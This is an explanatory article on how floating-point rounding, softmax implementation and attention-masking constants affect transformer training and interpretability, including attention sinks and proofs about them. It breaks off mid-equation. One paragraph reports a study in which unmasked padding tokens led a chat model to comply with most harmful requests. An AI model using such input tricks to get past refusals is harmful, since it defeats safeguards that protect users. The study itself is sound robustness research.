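# How numerical implementation choices affect the circuits transformers learn

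## Floating-point arithmetic, attention and circuits

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, are defined using real-number operations such as matrix products, exponentials and sums. Computers only approximate these operations. A program that trains or runs a transformer stores each number in a limited number of bits, rounds after nearly every operation, and settles details that the equations leave open, such as the order in which to add up a long sum. Engineers usually make these numerical implementation choices for speed or memory, assuming they won't change the resulting model.

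Two programs that would train the same model in exact arithmetic can give different results when computers round the numbers. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using a fast program for attention, the operation that moves information between words. The training loss exploded after several thousand steps. When they used a plainer program for the same formula in just one of the twelve layers, training on identical data stayed stable.

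That case concerns whether a model trains at all, but arithmetic might also have less visible effects when training succeeds. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work inside, describe trained models in terms of circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A circuit might exist because of the arithmetic used in training, or it might only appear to exist because of the arithmetic used in the analysis.

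### Number formats and rounding

A floating-point number has a sign bit $s$, an exponent $e$ and a fraction $f$, and for ordinary values it represents

$$(-1)^s \times 1.f \times 2^{e}.$$

The exponent bits set the range of magnitudes the format can represent, and the fraction bits set how closely its numbers are spaced. With $\mu$ fraction bits, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are $2^{-\mu}$ apart, and the gap doubles at 2, at 4, and at each later power of two. Rounding to the nearest available number shifts a value by at most half a gap, so within the format's normal range the relative error of one rounding is at most $2^{-\mu-1}$. Numerical analysts, including Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, call this bound the unit roundoff.

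Five floating-point formats matter for transformers, and the smallest, FP8, has two encodings. The ranges below come from *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) for the wider formats and from *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) for FP8.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest finite number | Smallest positive number at full precision | Gap just above 1 |
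|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | $1.80\times10^{308}$ | $2.22\times10^{-308}$ | $2.2\times10^{-16}$ |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | $3.40\times10^{38}$ | $1.18\times10^{-38}$ | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | $6.10\times10^{-5}$ | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | $3.39\times10^{38}$ | $1.18\times10^{-38}$ | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.0156 | 0.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | $6.10\times10^{-5}$ | 0.25 |

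FP16 and BF16 take the same space in memory, but BF16 has the range of FP32 and a spacing eight times coarser than that of FP16. The E4M3 encoding has no code for infinity, so an infinite value converted to it becomes NaN ("not a number"), which arithmetic also returns for undefined results such as infinity divided by infinity.

When representable numbers are coarsely spaced, adding a small number to a much larger one can leave the larger one unchanged. This is called absorption. For example, a BF16 counter that starts at 0 and repeatedly adds 1 stops increasing at 256. Above 256 the representable numbers are 2 apart, so 257 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard tie-breaking rule rounds it to 256. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) defines absorption in terms of exponents. With $p$ significant bits, counting the implied leading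 1, the sum $a+b$ returns $a$ when the exponent of $a$ exceeds that of $b$ by $p$ or more. The paper gives the FP32 cut-off for adding to 1 as $2^{-23}$. That is correct for arithmetic that discards the extra bits, but under the usual round-to-nearest rule the cut-off is half as large, $2^{-24}$.

Absorption also makes the order of addition matter. In BF16, $(256+1)+1$ gives 256, while $256+(1+1)$ gives 258. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, and the effect does not require extreme values. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all of them tiny. A matrix product inside a transformer contains sums of thousands of terms, and programs split those sums among processors in different ways. The results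 of two correct programs therefore often differ in the last few bits, and even a single program's results can change with the number of inputs it handles at once.

### Attention and softmax

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector of numbers for each token's position. Attention lets each position gather information from others. It runs in parallel in several attention heads, each with its own learned matrices, which turn the vectors into queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$. In the form that Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give for the Llama family of models, one head computes

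$$A=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}+M\right),\qquad O=AV,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. Each row of $QK^{\top}$ holds one position's scores against every position. Softmax turns the row into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head's output for that position is the average of the value vectors under those weights. For a row of scores $x_1,\dots,x_n$,

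$$\operatorname{softmax}(x)_j=\frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{x_i}}.$$

A second softmax at the end of the model converts the logits, the final scores for each possible next token, into probabilities. Training computes its loss from those probabilities, so rounding in softmax can enter both in attention and in the loss calculation.

The exponentials are the weak point. By the thresholds of Blanchard and colleagues, $e^x$ exceeds the largest finite number once $x$ passes 11.0 in FP16, 88.7 in FP32 and BF16, and 710 in FP64. The remedy is to subtract a constant $a$ from every score first:

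$$\frac{e^{x_j-a}}{\sum_i e^{x_i-a}}=\frac{e^{-a}\,e^{x_j}}{e^{-a}\sum_i e^{x_i}}=\frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_i e^{x_i}}.$$

The factor $e^{-a}$ cancels, so softmax does not change in exact arithmetic. Programs set $a$ to the largest score in the row. Every exponent is then zero or negative, so every exponential lies between 0 and 1 and cannot overflow. The exponential of a very negative number may still underflow to zero, but this is harmless because the sum already contains a 1 from the largest score. *The LogSumExp trick*, a tutorial, gives an example with scores of 768 and 1,024. In FP64, the direct formula divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN for both, while the shifted formula returns about $6.6\times10^{-112}$ and 1.

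The term $M$ in the attention formula is the causal mask. A model that learns to predict the next token must not see that token first, so $M$ is 0 where a position attends to itself or an earlier position and $-\infty$ where it would attend to a later one. Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, masked positions get zero weight. Some programs use a large negative number such as −10,000 instead of $-\infty$. Both constants work for ordinary rows, but they give different results in a row where every position is masked.

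Eager attention follows the formula literally and stores the whole matrix $A$. For a text of $N$ tokens, that matrix has $N^2$ entries per head, which takes a lot of memory for long texts. A kernel is a program for a graphics processor (GPU), and a fused kernel performs several operations in a single pass without writing the intermediate results to memory. FlashAttention, the best-known example, avoids storing $A$ by processing the keys and values block by block. It keeps a running maximum and a running sum for each row, rescales its partial results as it goes, and divides by the sum at the end, so its memory use grows in proportion to $N$. Analysts who want to look at the attention weights often switch to eager attention because FlashAttention never stores them in full.

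Mixed precision means using different number formats for different operations. Usually, most calculations run in FP16 or BF16, while the program keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 so that small updates are not lost to rounding. Matrix products typically take 16-bit inputs and accumulate their sums in 32 bits. Lowering precision can have very little effect on overall performance. Micikevicius and colleagues simulated FP8 training by clipping the inputs of matrix products to values FP8 can represent and doing the arithmetic in 16-bit formats. A GPT model with 22 billion parameters trained this way reached a perplexity (a measure of average prediction error, where lower is better) of 7.24, against 7.21 for the 16-bit run. However, perplexity is an average over a whole corpus, and two models can have the same perplexity while computing their predictions differently.

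### Looking inside a model

The vectors that pass from layer to layer make up the residual stream. A layer does not replace the vector at a position; it computes something from it and adds the result back. In most current models,

$$h_{i+1}=h_i+F_i(\operatorname{norm}(h_i)),$$

where $F_i$ is either an attention block or a feed-forward block, which processes each position on its own, and the normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, stress that every block reads from the stream and writes to it through linear maps. The stream thus works like a shared channel: a head in layer 2 can leave information there that a head in layer 9 picks up, with the layers between ignoring it.

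This additive structure allows a model to be described in terms of circuits. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. If "Harry Potter" occurs early in a passage and "Harry" later appears again, the circuit predicts "Potter" using two heads. The first records at each position which token came before it. The second, in a later layer, attends to the position where the recorded token is "Harry" and raises the logit of the token there, "Potter".

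Researchers commonly use activation patching to test whether a component belongs to a circuit. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". They save an internal value from the first run, such as the output of one head, and insert it at the same place in the second run. If the model's answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that head carries some of the relevant information. Researchers usually measure this effect as a change in the difference between two logits. Because of rounding, two correct implementations give slightly different logits even without a patch. The size of that difference is the noise floor, and patching effects below it can't be distinguished from rounding error.

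### Attention sinks and massive activations

Discussions of numerical problems in trained transformers often mention attention sinks and massive activations. An attention sink is a position, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. A massive activation is a value in the residual stream that is far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports ratios of up to 100,000. In LLaMA2-7B, these values appear in only two coordinates of the vector, 1415 and 2533, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. They hardly vary with the input and act like fixed bias terms.

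One explanation of attention sinks is that softmax makes the weights in each row sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to gather must still put its attention somewhere. Models seem to readily use a token provided for this purpose. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) compares two 160-million-parameter models, one trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every sample. In that model, attention concentrated on the sink token across layers and heads.

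According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), sinks result from massive activations, not softmax. One layer abruptly enlarges the first token's vector and makes it nearly identical across inputs, and this collapse causes sinks in the layers after it. Experiments that separate the two phenomena count against this as a general explanation. When Sun and colleagues (2026) changed how models normalise the residual stream, massive activations shrank but sinks remained. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports the same outcome when the gradients flowing through the value vectors are weakened. Massive activations may well be the usual route to a sink in standard models, but a model can form sinks without them.

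Both accounts would hold in exact arithmetic, so finding an attention sink in a model is not evidence that rounding caused it. The large values do increase rounding error in the coordinates where they occur. Near 1,000, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 4 apart, so if the residual stream is in BF16, a later layer that adds 1 to a coordinate of that size leaves it unchanged.

### Two distinctions

Some numerical implementation choices, such as subtracting the row maximum before softmax, would not change a transformer's output in exact arithmetic. If such a choice changes the trained model, the cause must be floating-point rounding, overflow or underflow.

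Other choices change the function being computed, even though engineers may adopt them for numerical reasons. StableMax, which Prieto and colleagues propose as a replacement for softmax in the training loss, replaces the exponential with a function that grows only linearly, $x+1$ for scores of zero or more and $1/(1-x)$ for negative ones. For the scores 0 and 2, softmax gives the second option a probability of 0.88 and StableMax gives it 0.75, and this difference remains at any precision. A model trained with StableMax may therefore differ from an otherwise identical model trained with softmax because of the new function, reduced rounding error, or both. Varying the number format while keeping the function fixed isolates the effect of rounding more cleanly.

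Effects also differ in where they reside. A learned artefact is a mechanism present in the trained weights because of a numerical implementation choice. One example is the abnormally large query weights that Qiu and Yao trace to accumulated rounding error, although these are a malfunction rather than a working circuit. Anyone who examines the weights will find them, whatever precision they use.

A measurement artefact is a mechanism that an analysis reports, or misses, because of the arithmetic or code used for the analysis. Suppose a logit is 20 and patching a head raises it by 0.05. BF16 numbers near 20 are 0.125 apart, so a program that stores logits in BF16 rounds the result back to 20, and the head appears to have no effect. If the true effect were 0.07, the program would report 0.125, nearly twice the true value. Repeating the analysis on the same weights in FP32 corrects both errors.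 Repeating the analysis cannot show that a mechanism is a learned artefact, however. That requires training a second model with the other numerical choice but the same starting weights, data order and other conditions, because ordinary variation between training runs can also change what a model learns.

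## What masking constants do, from arithmetic and code

Programmers have written the attention mask in three ways. Some programs add a large negative constant $C$ to each forbidden score $s$, giving $s+C$. Others replace $s$ with $C$. Others use minus infinity, for which adding and replacing give the same result.

In exact arithmetic, a finite constant never fully removes a position. With $C=-10{,}000$, the exponential at a forbidden position shrinks by a factor of about $10^{4343}$ but stays above zero. None of the formats in the table above can store a number that small, so the choice of constant usually makes no difference.

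### Ordinary rows

In an ordinary causal row, a position can attend at least to itself, so the row always has an allowed score. FP32 can represent numbers down to about $1.4\times10^{-45}$ at reduced precision, so the exponential of anything below about −104 rounds to zero. When a program adds −10,000 to forbidden scores, a forbidden score would have to exceed the largest allowed score by nearly 9,900 before the addition to receive any weight.

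The gradient vanishes as well. If $A_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, softmax passes back

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=A_j\Big(g_j-\sum_k A_k g_k\Big)$$

to the score, which is zero when $A_j$ is zero. The value vector at $j$ receives $A_j$ times the gradient of the head's output, which is also zero. Overwriting cuts off the score's gradient in any case, because the constant does not depend on the score it replaced. kenkenpa2126, in *The way to mask attention matrices in Flax*, had worried that the finite constant in Flax, a neural-network library, would let gradients through to masked positions. Another user replied with a small test in which the gradient was blocked, and noted that any constant would do the same.

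Masking therefore leaves the allowed scores unchanged and turns the forbidden ones into exact zeros, whether the constant is −10,000, $-10^9$ or $-\infty$. Two deterministic training runs that differ only in this constant stay identical to the last bit, so no circuit can depend on it.

Changing the mask can also change which attention kernel runs. *SAFE-DiT* (Yin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that in image-generating transformers, passing a mask with no mathematical effect made PyTorch switch to a different kernel, which was 4.1 to 5.8 times slower on long sequences. A comparison of two masks therefore has to use the same kernel for both, or the results will also include rounding differences between the kernels.

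### Rows with nothing to attend to

Different constants do give different results in a fully masked row. Such rows usually come from left padding, where a program adds padding tokens to the start of shorter texts so that it can process texts of different lengths together. The causal mask hides everything after a padding token and the padding mask hides all padding, so the token has nothing left to attend to.

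Packed sequences, which join several short documents and block attention between them, can produce the same situation in the filler at the end, and so can local attention windows. With right padding, a padding token can normally attend to the real text before it. But if the window covers 256 positions, a padding token 256 or more places after the last real token has only padding in its window.

If a program adds the same finite constant to every score in a fully masked row, the constant cancels because softmax is shift-invariant. Yin and colleagues prove more generally that an additive mask leaves attention unchanged for all possible scores if and only if it is constant within each row. In exact arithmetic, the token therefore attends to the forbidden positions as if there were no mask.

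In floating point, the outcome depends on how much of each score survives the addition. The number 10,000 lies between $2^{13}$ and $2^{14}$, so neighbouring numbers there are $2^{13-\mu}$ apart in a format with $\mu$ fraction bits. That is about 0.001 in FP32, 8 in FP16 and 64 in BF16. Around $10^9$, FP32 numbers are also 64 apart. Here is what happens to a row with scores of 5, 3, 1 and −2, all forbidden:

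| Treatment | Spacing near the constant | Scores that survive, relative to the constant | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | – | 5, 3, 1, −2 | 0.866, 0.117, 0.016, 0.001 |
| Add −10,000 in FP32 | 0.001 | 5, 3, 1, −2 | 0.866, 0.117, 0.016, 0.001 |
| Add −10,000 in FP16 | 8 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.999, then 0.0003 each |
| Add −10,000 in BF16 | 64 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 each |
| Add $-10^9$ in FP32 | 64 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 each |
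| Overwrite with any finite constant | – | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 each |
| Minus infinity | – | none | NaN |

In FP16, $5-10{,}000=-9{,}995$ rounds to −9,992, while the other three sums all round to −10,000, so the gap between the top two scores grows from 2 to 8. BF16 cannot represent −10,000 and stores −9,984, and adding any score between −32 and 32 leaves that number unchanged. The rounding depends on the format in which the program does the addition, and converting the sums to FP32 before softmax does not restore the lost digits.

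If every score in a row is masked with $-\infty$, the largest score is also $-\infty$, and subtracting it from the others gives $-\infty-(-\infty)$, which is undefined. *Add a private _safe_softmax*, the description of a change to PyTorch, shows that softmax returns four NaNs for four scores of $-\infty$, but 0.25 each for four scores of $-10^6$.

### What common programs do

The original BERT code adds −10,000 to the scores of padding tokens. BERT reads text in both directions, so every query can still attend to the real text, and a row is fully masked only if the whole input is padding. OpenAI's original GPT-2 code multiplies each forbidden score by zero and then subtracts $10^{10}$, which in effect replaces the score with $-10^{10}$. The same formula would fail in FP16, where $10^{10}$ becomes infinity. At allowed positions the code multiplies this constant by zero, and infinity times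 zero gives NaN.

Two copies of the GPT-2 implementation in Hugging Face's widely used library have different masking constants. *modeling gpt2* stores −10,000, while *Update modeling_gpt2.py* uses the lowest finite number in the scores' format, which is about $-3.4\times10^{38}$ in FP32 and −65,504 in FP16. The library's BERT code also uses the lowest finite number, in place of BERT's original −10,000.

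Combining a causal mask with a padding mask can let padding tokens attend to later real tokens, which the causal mask should prevent. Suppose a program overwrites the scores of future positions with −10,000 and then adds −10,000 to the scores of padding positions. In the row of a left-padding token, earlier padding then has a score of $s-10{,}000$, later padding has −20,000, and later real tokens have −10,000. Softmax gives weight to the later real tokens but not to the later padding. Using the lowest finite number for both steps has much the same result, because later padding overflows to minus infinity while earlier padding and later real tokens tie. Padding positions can therefore carry information about the text that follows them.

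TransformerLens, a library that interpretability researchers use to read and edit a model's internal values, now masks with minus infinity. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026) lists the May 2026 code, which combines the causal and padding masks into a single table of allowed pairs and sets the scores of all other pairs to $-\infty$. After softmax, the code replaces any NaN with zero, so a fully masked row gets only zero weights. An analyst who averages attention patterns over all positions, including padding, would get a different result from this code than from code that spreads a fully masked row's weight evenly.

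PyTorch adopted the same rule for its own attention functions. Its developers had considered attending uniformly in fully masked rows, but originally chose to return NaN, partly because that was easier and partly because users could discard those outputs. A change described in PyTorch's notes makes the output zero instead, in the step-by-step version and two fused kernels. Calling softmax directly on a row of minus infinities still gives NaN.

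The new rule depends on what kind of mask the user passes. The reference code in PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.scaled dot product attention* turns masked entries in a boolean mask into minus infinity, so a fully masked row gives zero. It adds a numeric mask to the scores as is. If the user fills a row with −10,000s, no NaN arises, the zero rule never applies, and in FP32 the token attends almost as if it had no mask.

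Replacing NaN with zero can also hide a real fault. If a score overflows to plus infinity, softmax returns NaN for the whole row, and both libraries turn that into zeros. The head would then appear to attend to nothing. The PyTorch developers knew about this and described a version that checks specifically for fully masked rows, but decided against it because it would be slower.

### Whether these rows can affect real tokens

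Under a causal mask, a real token can always attend to itself, so fully masked rows belong to padding and filler. The padding mask also stops real tokens from attending to those positions. Attention is the only step in a standard transformer that moves information between positions, so the output of a fully masked row never reaches a real token. If the loss also ignores padding, these rows contribute no gradient, and training is the same whether their attention weights are uniform, close to their unmasked values, or zero.

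An attention weight of zero doesn't cancel a NaN value, because zero times NaN is NaN. If a padding token's output becomes NaN in one layer, its value vector in the next layer is NaN too. Attention multiplies that vector by zero and adds the result to a real token's weighted sum, so the real token's output also becomes NaN.

The backward pass has the same problem, even in a single layer. In *Masked Query Gradient Flow to Keys and Values*, a PyTorch user masked out one query completely and excluded its output from the loss. The gradient for the values is the transposed matrix of attention weights multiplied by the gradient of the outputs. The excluded output's gradient was zero, but its attention weights were NaN, so every value in that example received a NaN gradient. A reply suggested using a large negative number instead of minus infinity. This failure is hard to miss because it breaks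 training, so it cannot produce a different circuit unnoticed.

A model can also be affected if a later step reads the padding positions. In *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a Hugging Face user who had fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 with a classification layer on top reports that upgrading Transformers from version 4.41.0 to 4.42.0 changed the classifier's scores for the same text. The test input had nine padding tokens followed by three real ones. The vectors for the real tokens matched to the digits printed, but those for the padding changed, with the first number going from −0.135 to −0.051.

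The user later attributed this to the library's default switching from eager attention to a fused version. But *Inconsistent GPT2Model results between transformers versions* describes the same user meeting the problem again between versions 4.50.0 and 4.52.3, with eager attention in both. The user called the loss in performance "too big to be ignored" and settled on an intermediate version. The classification layer had apparently learned to use whatever the old code left at the padding positions. If so, this dependence was an artefact of how the library handled masks, but several things changed between versions and the posts do not isolate the effect of the masking constant.

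Leaving padding unmasked is a different and more serious error, because real tokens then attend to it. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, tested this on ten chat models by putting up to 128 padding tokens before each prompt and marking them as valid input. Four or more badly damaged the responses of both Llama 2 models and the smallest first-generation Qwen model, while the Gemma models held up well. Llama 3.1 8B mostly refused harmful requests with fewer than 32 padding tokens but complied with 77.5% of them at 128. The models had been trained with padding masked, so the experiment measures how they react to unfamiliar input and doesn't show what they would have learned without the mask.

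### Constants small enough to leak

*THE-X* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2022) recommends masking constants much smaller in magnitude, between −2 and −5. Its method runs transformers on encrypted data, where the available operations cannot compute an exponential or a division. It therefore replaces softmax with an approximation that includes a small neural network, trained on scores between −3 and 3. A masked score of minus infinity is far outside that range and ruins the result.

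In ordinary softmax, those values would leave masked positions with substantial weight. If a masked position and an allowed one start with equal scores, adding −5 to the masked score gives that position 0.7% of the allowed one's weight, and adding −2 gives it 13.5%. The total weight on masked positions also grows with their number. With one real token and 100 padding tokens, all with equal scores before masking, a constant of −5 would send 40% of the attention to padding. Choosing such a constant changes the function the model computes, and this effect is unrelated to number formats.

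Chen and colleagues tested different mask values on a two-layer BERT model trained to pick out names of people, places and organisations. With the softmax approximation, accuracy depended heavily on the mask value. When they fine-tuned the ordinary model with different values, the change in its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was "indistinguishable". This is some evidence that a model can tolerate or adapt to different masks, but it is little evidence about circuits, because they did not examine the model's internal mechanisms.

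### Defining what a mask should do

Two projects from 2026 try to specify masking exactly. Gong (2026), in *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens*, asks when a token can be truly inert, and defines an attention operation as null consistent if it meets four conditions:

- A token whose vector is zero produces an output of zero.
- Adding zero-vector tokens to the positions being read changes no existing output or weight.
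- In self-attention, adding a zero-vector token leaves the old outputs alone and gives the new token an output of zero.
- A row with nothing to attend to gives zero weights and a zero output.

Standard softmax attention fails the first two even in exact arithmetic. A zero query gives every position a score of zero, so the output is the plain average of the values. A zero key also gives a score of zero, which adds $e^0=1$ to the denominator and shrinks all the other weights. Gong's alternative, OAttention, gives each token a presence $p_i=\lVert h_i\rVert^2/(\tau+\lVert h_i\rVert^2)$, where $h_i$ is its vector and $\tau$ is a small positive constant. An allowed pair with score $s_{ij}$ gets the unnormalised weight $a_{ij}=p_j e^{s_{ij}}$, and a forbidden pair gets $a_{ij}=0$. The output is then

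$$O_i=p_i\cdot\frac{\sum_j a_{ij}v_j}{\varepsilon+\sum_j a_{ij}}.$$

In a fully masked row, the numerator is zero and the denominator is the small positive number $\varepsilon$, so the output is zero rather than NaN. In GPU tests, fully masked rows gave exact zeros, and all FP32, FP16 and BF16 cases stayed finite. Inserting zero-vector tokens changed existing outputs by at most $4.5\times10^{-8}$, which Gong attributes to the order of addition.

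Changing attention alone did not keep the inserted tokens at zero. In a two-block transformer, position encodings, normalisation and bias terms turned them into nonzero vectors, with entries as large as 7.98 under both standard attention and OAttention. They stayed at zero when Gong applied the same presence factor to those other components, and in a separate OAttention model with no position encodings, no feed-forward bias terms and no learned parameters in its normalisation. Padding positions in an ordinary transformer also become nonzero even when attention adds nothing to them, so the padding mask has to hide them in every layer.

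TorchLean is a library for stating and proving facts about neural networks in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs by computer. Its *BugZoo*, a collection of common mistakes, has an example on attention masks that includes a Lean proof that every future position gets a weight of exactly zero. The proof uses the extended real numbers, where $e^{-\infty}=0$, and the library's softmax writes a zero into the numerator for each blocked position instead of treating a large finite number as minus infinity.

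That is the right choice for real numbers, where $e^{-10{,}000}$ is positive. In an ordinary row, −10,000 works just as well because of underflow, which the theorem does not describe. *TorchLean* (2026) similarly keeps its proofs separate from fast execution, because Lean runs its built-in floating-point operations through outside code that the proof checker cannot inspect. The theorem establishes what a correct mask means, but a particular GPU program still needs its own check.

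### The experiment nobody has reported

None of this work trains matched models that differ only in their masking constant and compares their circuits. The arithmetic gives a clear idea of what such an experiment should find, and it would take little compute because a two-layer transformer is large enough to learn the induction circuit. Researchers could train three copies from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order, using the same deterministic eager attention program. One copy would add −10,000 to masked scores, another would overwrite them with $-10^9$, and the third would use minus infinity and set fully masked rows to zero. Repeating the set in FP32 and BF16 would test the spacing effect.

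On text without padding, the final weights should be identical within each number format. The same should hold for left-padded text if the loss ignores padding. Any difference would point to a bug or an unnoticed change in the computation.

A third version would include padding positions in the loss, or feed them to a classifier as the GPT-2 user did. The choice of constant could then change the learned weights. Adding −10,000 to the scores in FP32 lets gradients reach the queries and keys of padding tokens, overwriting the scores lets gradients reach only the values, and a zero output blocks gradients to all three. Testing whether the circuits also differ would require repeating the training with several random seeds, patching the same heads in each model, and checking whether changing the constant matters more than changing the seed. A run with a leaky constant such as −5 would be a positive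 control, since its masked positions receive non-negligible attention from the start.

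## What proofs say about softmax and rounding

Masking constants rarely affect what a transformer learns, but the choice of softmax can, even in exact arithmetic. Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that, for one kind of task, every sufficiently accurate model must form an attention sink because its attention weights have to sum to 1. The proof uses real numbers, so the result doesn't depend on rounding.

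### A task that requires a sink

Each input in Ran-Milo's task begins with a fixed token called BOS ("beginning of sequence"). One later token, at a random position $j$, is the trigger, and the rest are ordinary tokens. The first three coordinates of each token's vector mark which kind it is. The others hold random content drawn from a continuous distribution, except that BOS has no content. The correct output at position $i$ is

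$$y^{(i)}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j}x^{(k)} & \text{if } i=j,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the input BOS, $a$, $b$, trigger $t$, $c$, the model must output $(a+b+t)/3$ at the fourth position and zero at the other four.

The task is modeled on attention heads that earlier researchers found in language models. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Another, in Llama 2 7B, is active on code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

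Ran-Milo measures a model's loss by its worst error at any position of any input. For softmax models with one layer and one head, Ran-Milo proves that for any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is a loss $\eta>0$ such that every model with loss at most $\eta$ gives BOS at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention at all non-trigger positions, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the inputs. The theorem gives no value for $\eta$, so it doesn't show how accurate a model must become before a sink appears.

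The proof starts with BOS, the first token. The output at position $i$ is $\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}Vx^{(k)}$, where $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the attention weight and $V$ combines the value and output matrices. BOS can attend only to itself, and its output must be zero, so $V$ must map BOS to almost zero. Attention on BOS therefore adds almost nothing to any output.

Suppose a position that should output zero regularly gives a fixed share $\gamma$ of its attention to an ordinary token $x$. Ran-Milo shortens the sequence to rule out the possibility that the contributions of several tokens cancel. Removing tokens can only raise the softmax weights of those that remain, and in sequences of two or three tokens every contribution must be small for the output to be near zero. This gives $\lVert Vx\rVert\le 4\eta/\gamma$, so the model has nearly erased the content of $x$.

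Because this happens with positive probability and the content is continuous, the model must also have erased two tokens $z$ and $z'$ that differ noticeably in just one content coordinate. Ran-Milo places each before the same trigger to form the inputs (BOS, $z$, $t$) and (BOS, $z'$, $t$). The correct outputs at the trigger differ by $(z-z')/2$. But having erased both tokens, the model can output only a multiple of the fixed vector $Vt$, apart from a small error. The proof chooses the coordinate so that $z-z'$ is not parallel to $Vt$, which means the model cannot get both outputs right.

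An ordinary token is therefore a bad place to put unused attention, because the model may need its content later. The trigger is also a bad place, because when it is at position 2, the correct output is the trigger itself. $V$ therefore has to preserve it, and later positions can put at most $4\eta/(1-2\eta)$ of their attention on it, or about 4% for $\eta=0.01$. This leaves BOS as the only place for the unused attention.

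ReLU attention solves the same task without a sink. At position $i$, it replaces negative scores with zero and divides the rest by $i-1$, so the weights don't have to sum to 1. In Ran-Milo's construction, the trigger has a score of 1 with itself and every ordinary token and a score of 0 with BOS. A trigger at position 4 produces weights of 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which give exactly the required average. Every other position has only zero scores and outputs exactly zero.

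Ran-Milo trained small models on sequences of 16 tokens until the largest error in a batch fell below 0.01, and their behavior was consistent with both results. Across 1,000 test inputs with the trigger at position 8, the one-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention on BOS at every non-trigger position. The ReLU model reached similar accuracy with almost no attention on BOS.

### How far the theorem reaches

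The theorem guarantees much less for models with several layers. If the trigger is at position 3 or later, then with high probability at least one layer has a sink at one or more non-trigger positions after BOS. The theorem doesn't specify which layer or which positions. It also covers only stacks of attention layers, without residual connections or feed-forward blocks.

Ran-Milo's larger trained models did have residual connections and several heads. All four heads of a two-layer softmax model formed strong sinks. In a four-layer model with four heads per layer, some heads formed sinks, but one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention. ReLU versions of both models formed no sinks.

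Ran-Milo expects the argument to extend to related tasks, such as retrieving one marked token, but has not proved it for them. Predicting the next word doesn't require any particular head to output exactly zero, so the theorem doesn't prove that language models need sinks. If a language model learns a trigger-dependent head of this kind, the theorem gives a good reason to expect a sink.

Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, object to an assumption behind the step that moves tokens to the start of the sequence. The assumption is that any pair of tokens that can occur at later positions can also occur at positions 2 and 3. Their version accounts for position encodings and doesn't need this assumption. Under conditions they checked in pretrained models, a head outputs zero for some tokens if and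 only if it has a sink.

Súkeník and colleagues also consider an idle head that attends to its own position instead of outputting zero. Such a head exchanges no information between tokens and acts like a small feed-forward layer. The researchers found this diagonal pattern in pretrained transformers too. They prove that sinks need smaller weights than diagonal attention in a wide range of settings, which would favour sinks when training penalises large weights.

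Even where a sink is necessary, the theorem doesn't determine which circuit produces it. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), Ran-Milo and two co-authors traced the sink in GPT-2-style models to particular components. Other models lack some of those components and still form sinks, so different architectures must produce them in different ways.

### Sinks from training dynamics

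Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, explain attention sinks as a result of training dynamics. Entropy measures how evenly a head spreads its attention, and it is lowest when all the weight is on one token. They study a simplified head with output $\sum_i s_i v_i$, where $s=\operatorname{softmax}(a)$. Training can change the scores $a_i$ and the value vectors $v_i$ freely, and it follows gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

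Let $\beta_*$ be the direction that leads to the correct answer and $u_i=\langle\beta_*,v_i\rangle$ the amount that value $i$ contributes in that direction. With the logistic loss, the two-class version of the usual language-model loss, training follows

$$\dot u_i=g\,\lVert\beta_*\rVert^2 s_i,\qquad \dot a_i=g\,s_i\Big(u_i-\sum_k s_k u_k\Big),$$

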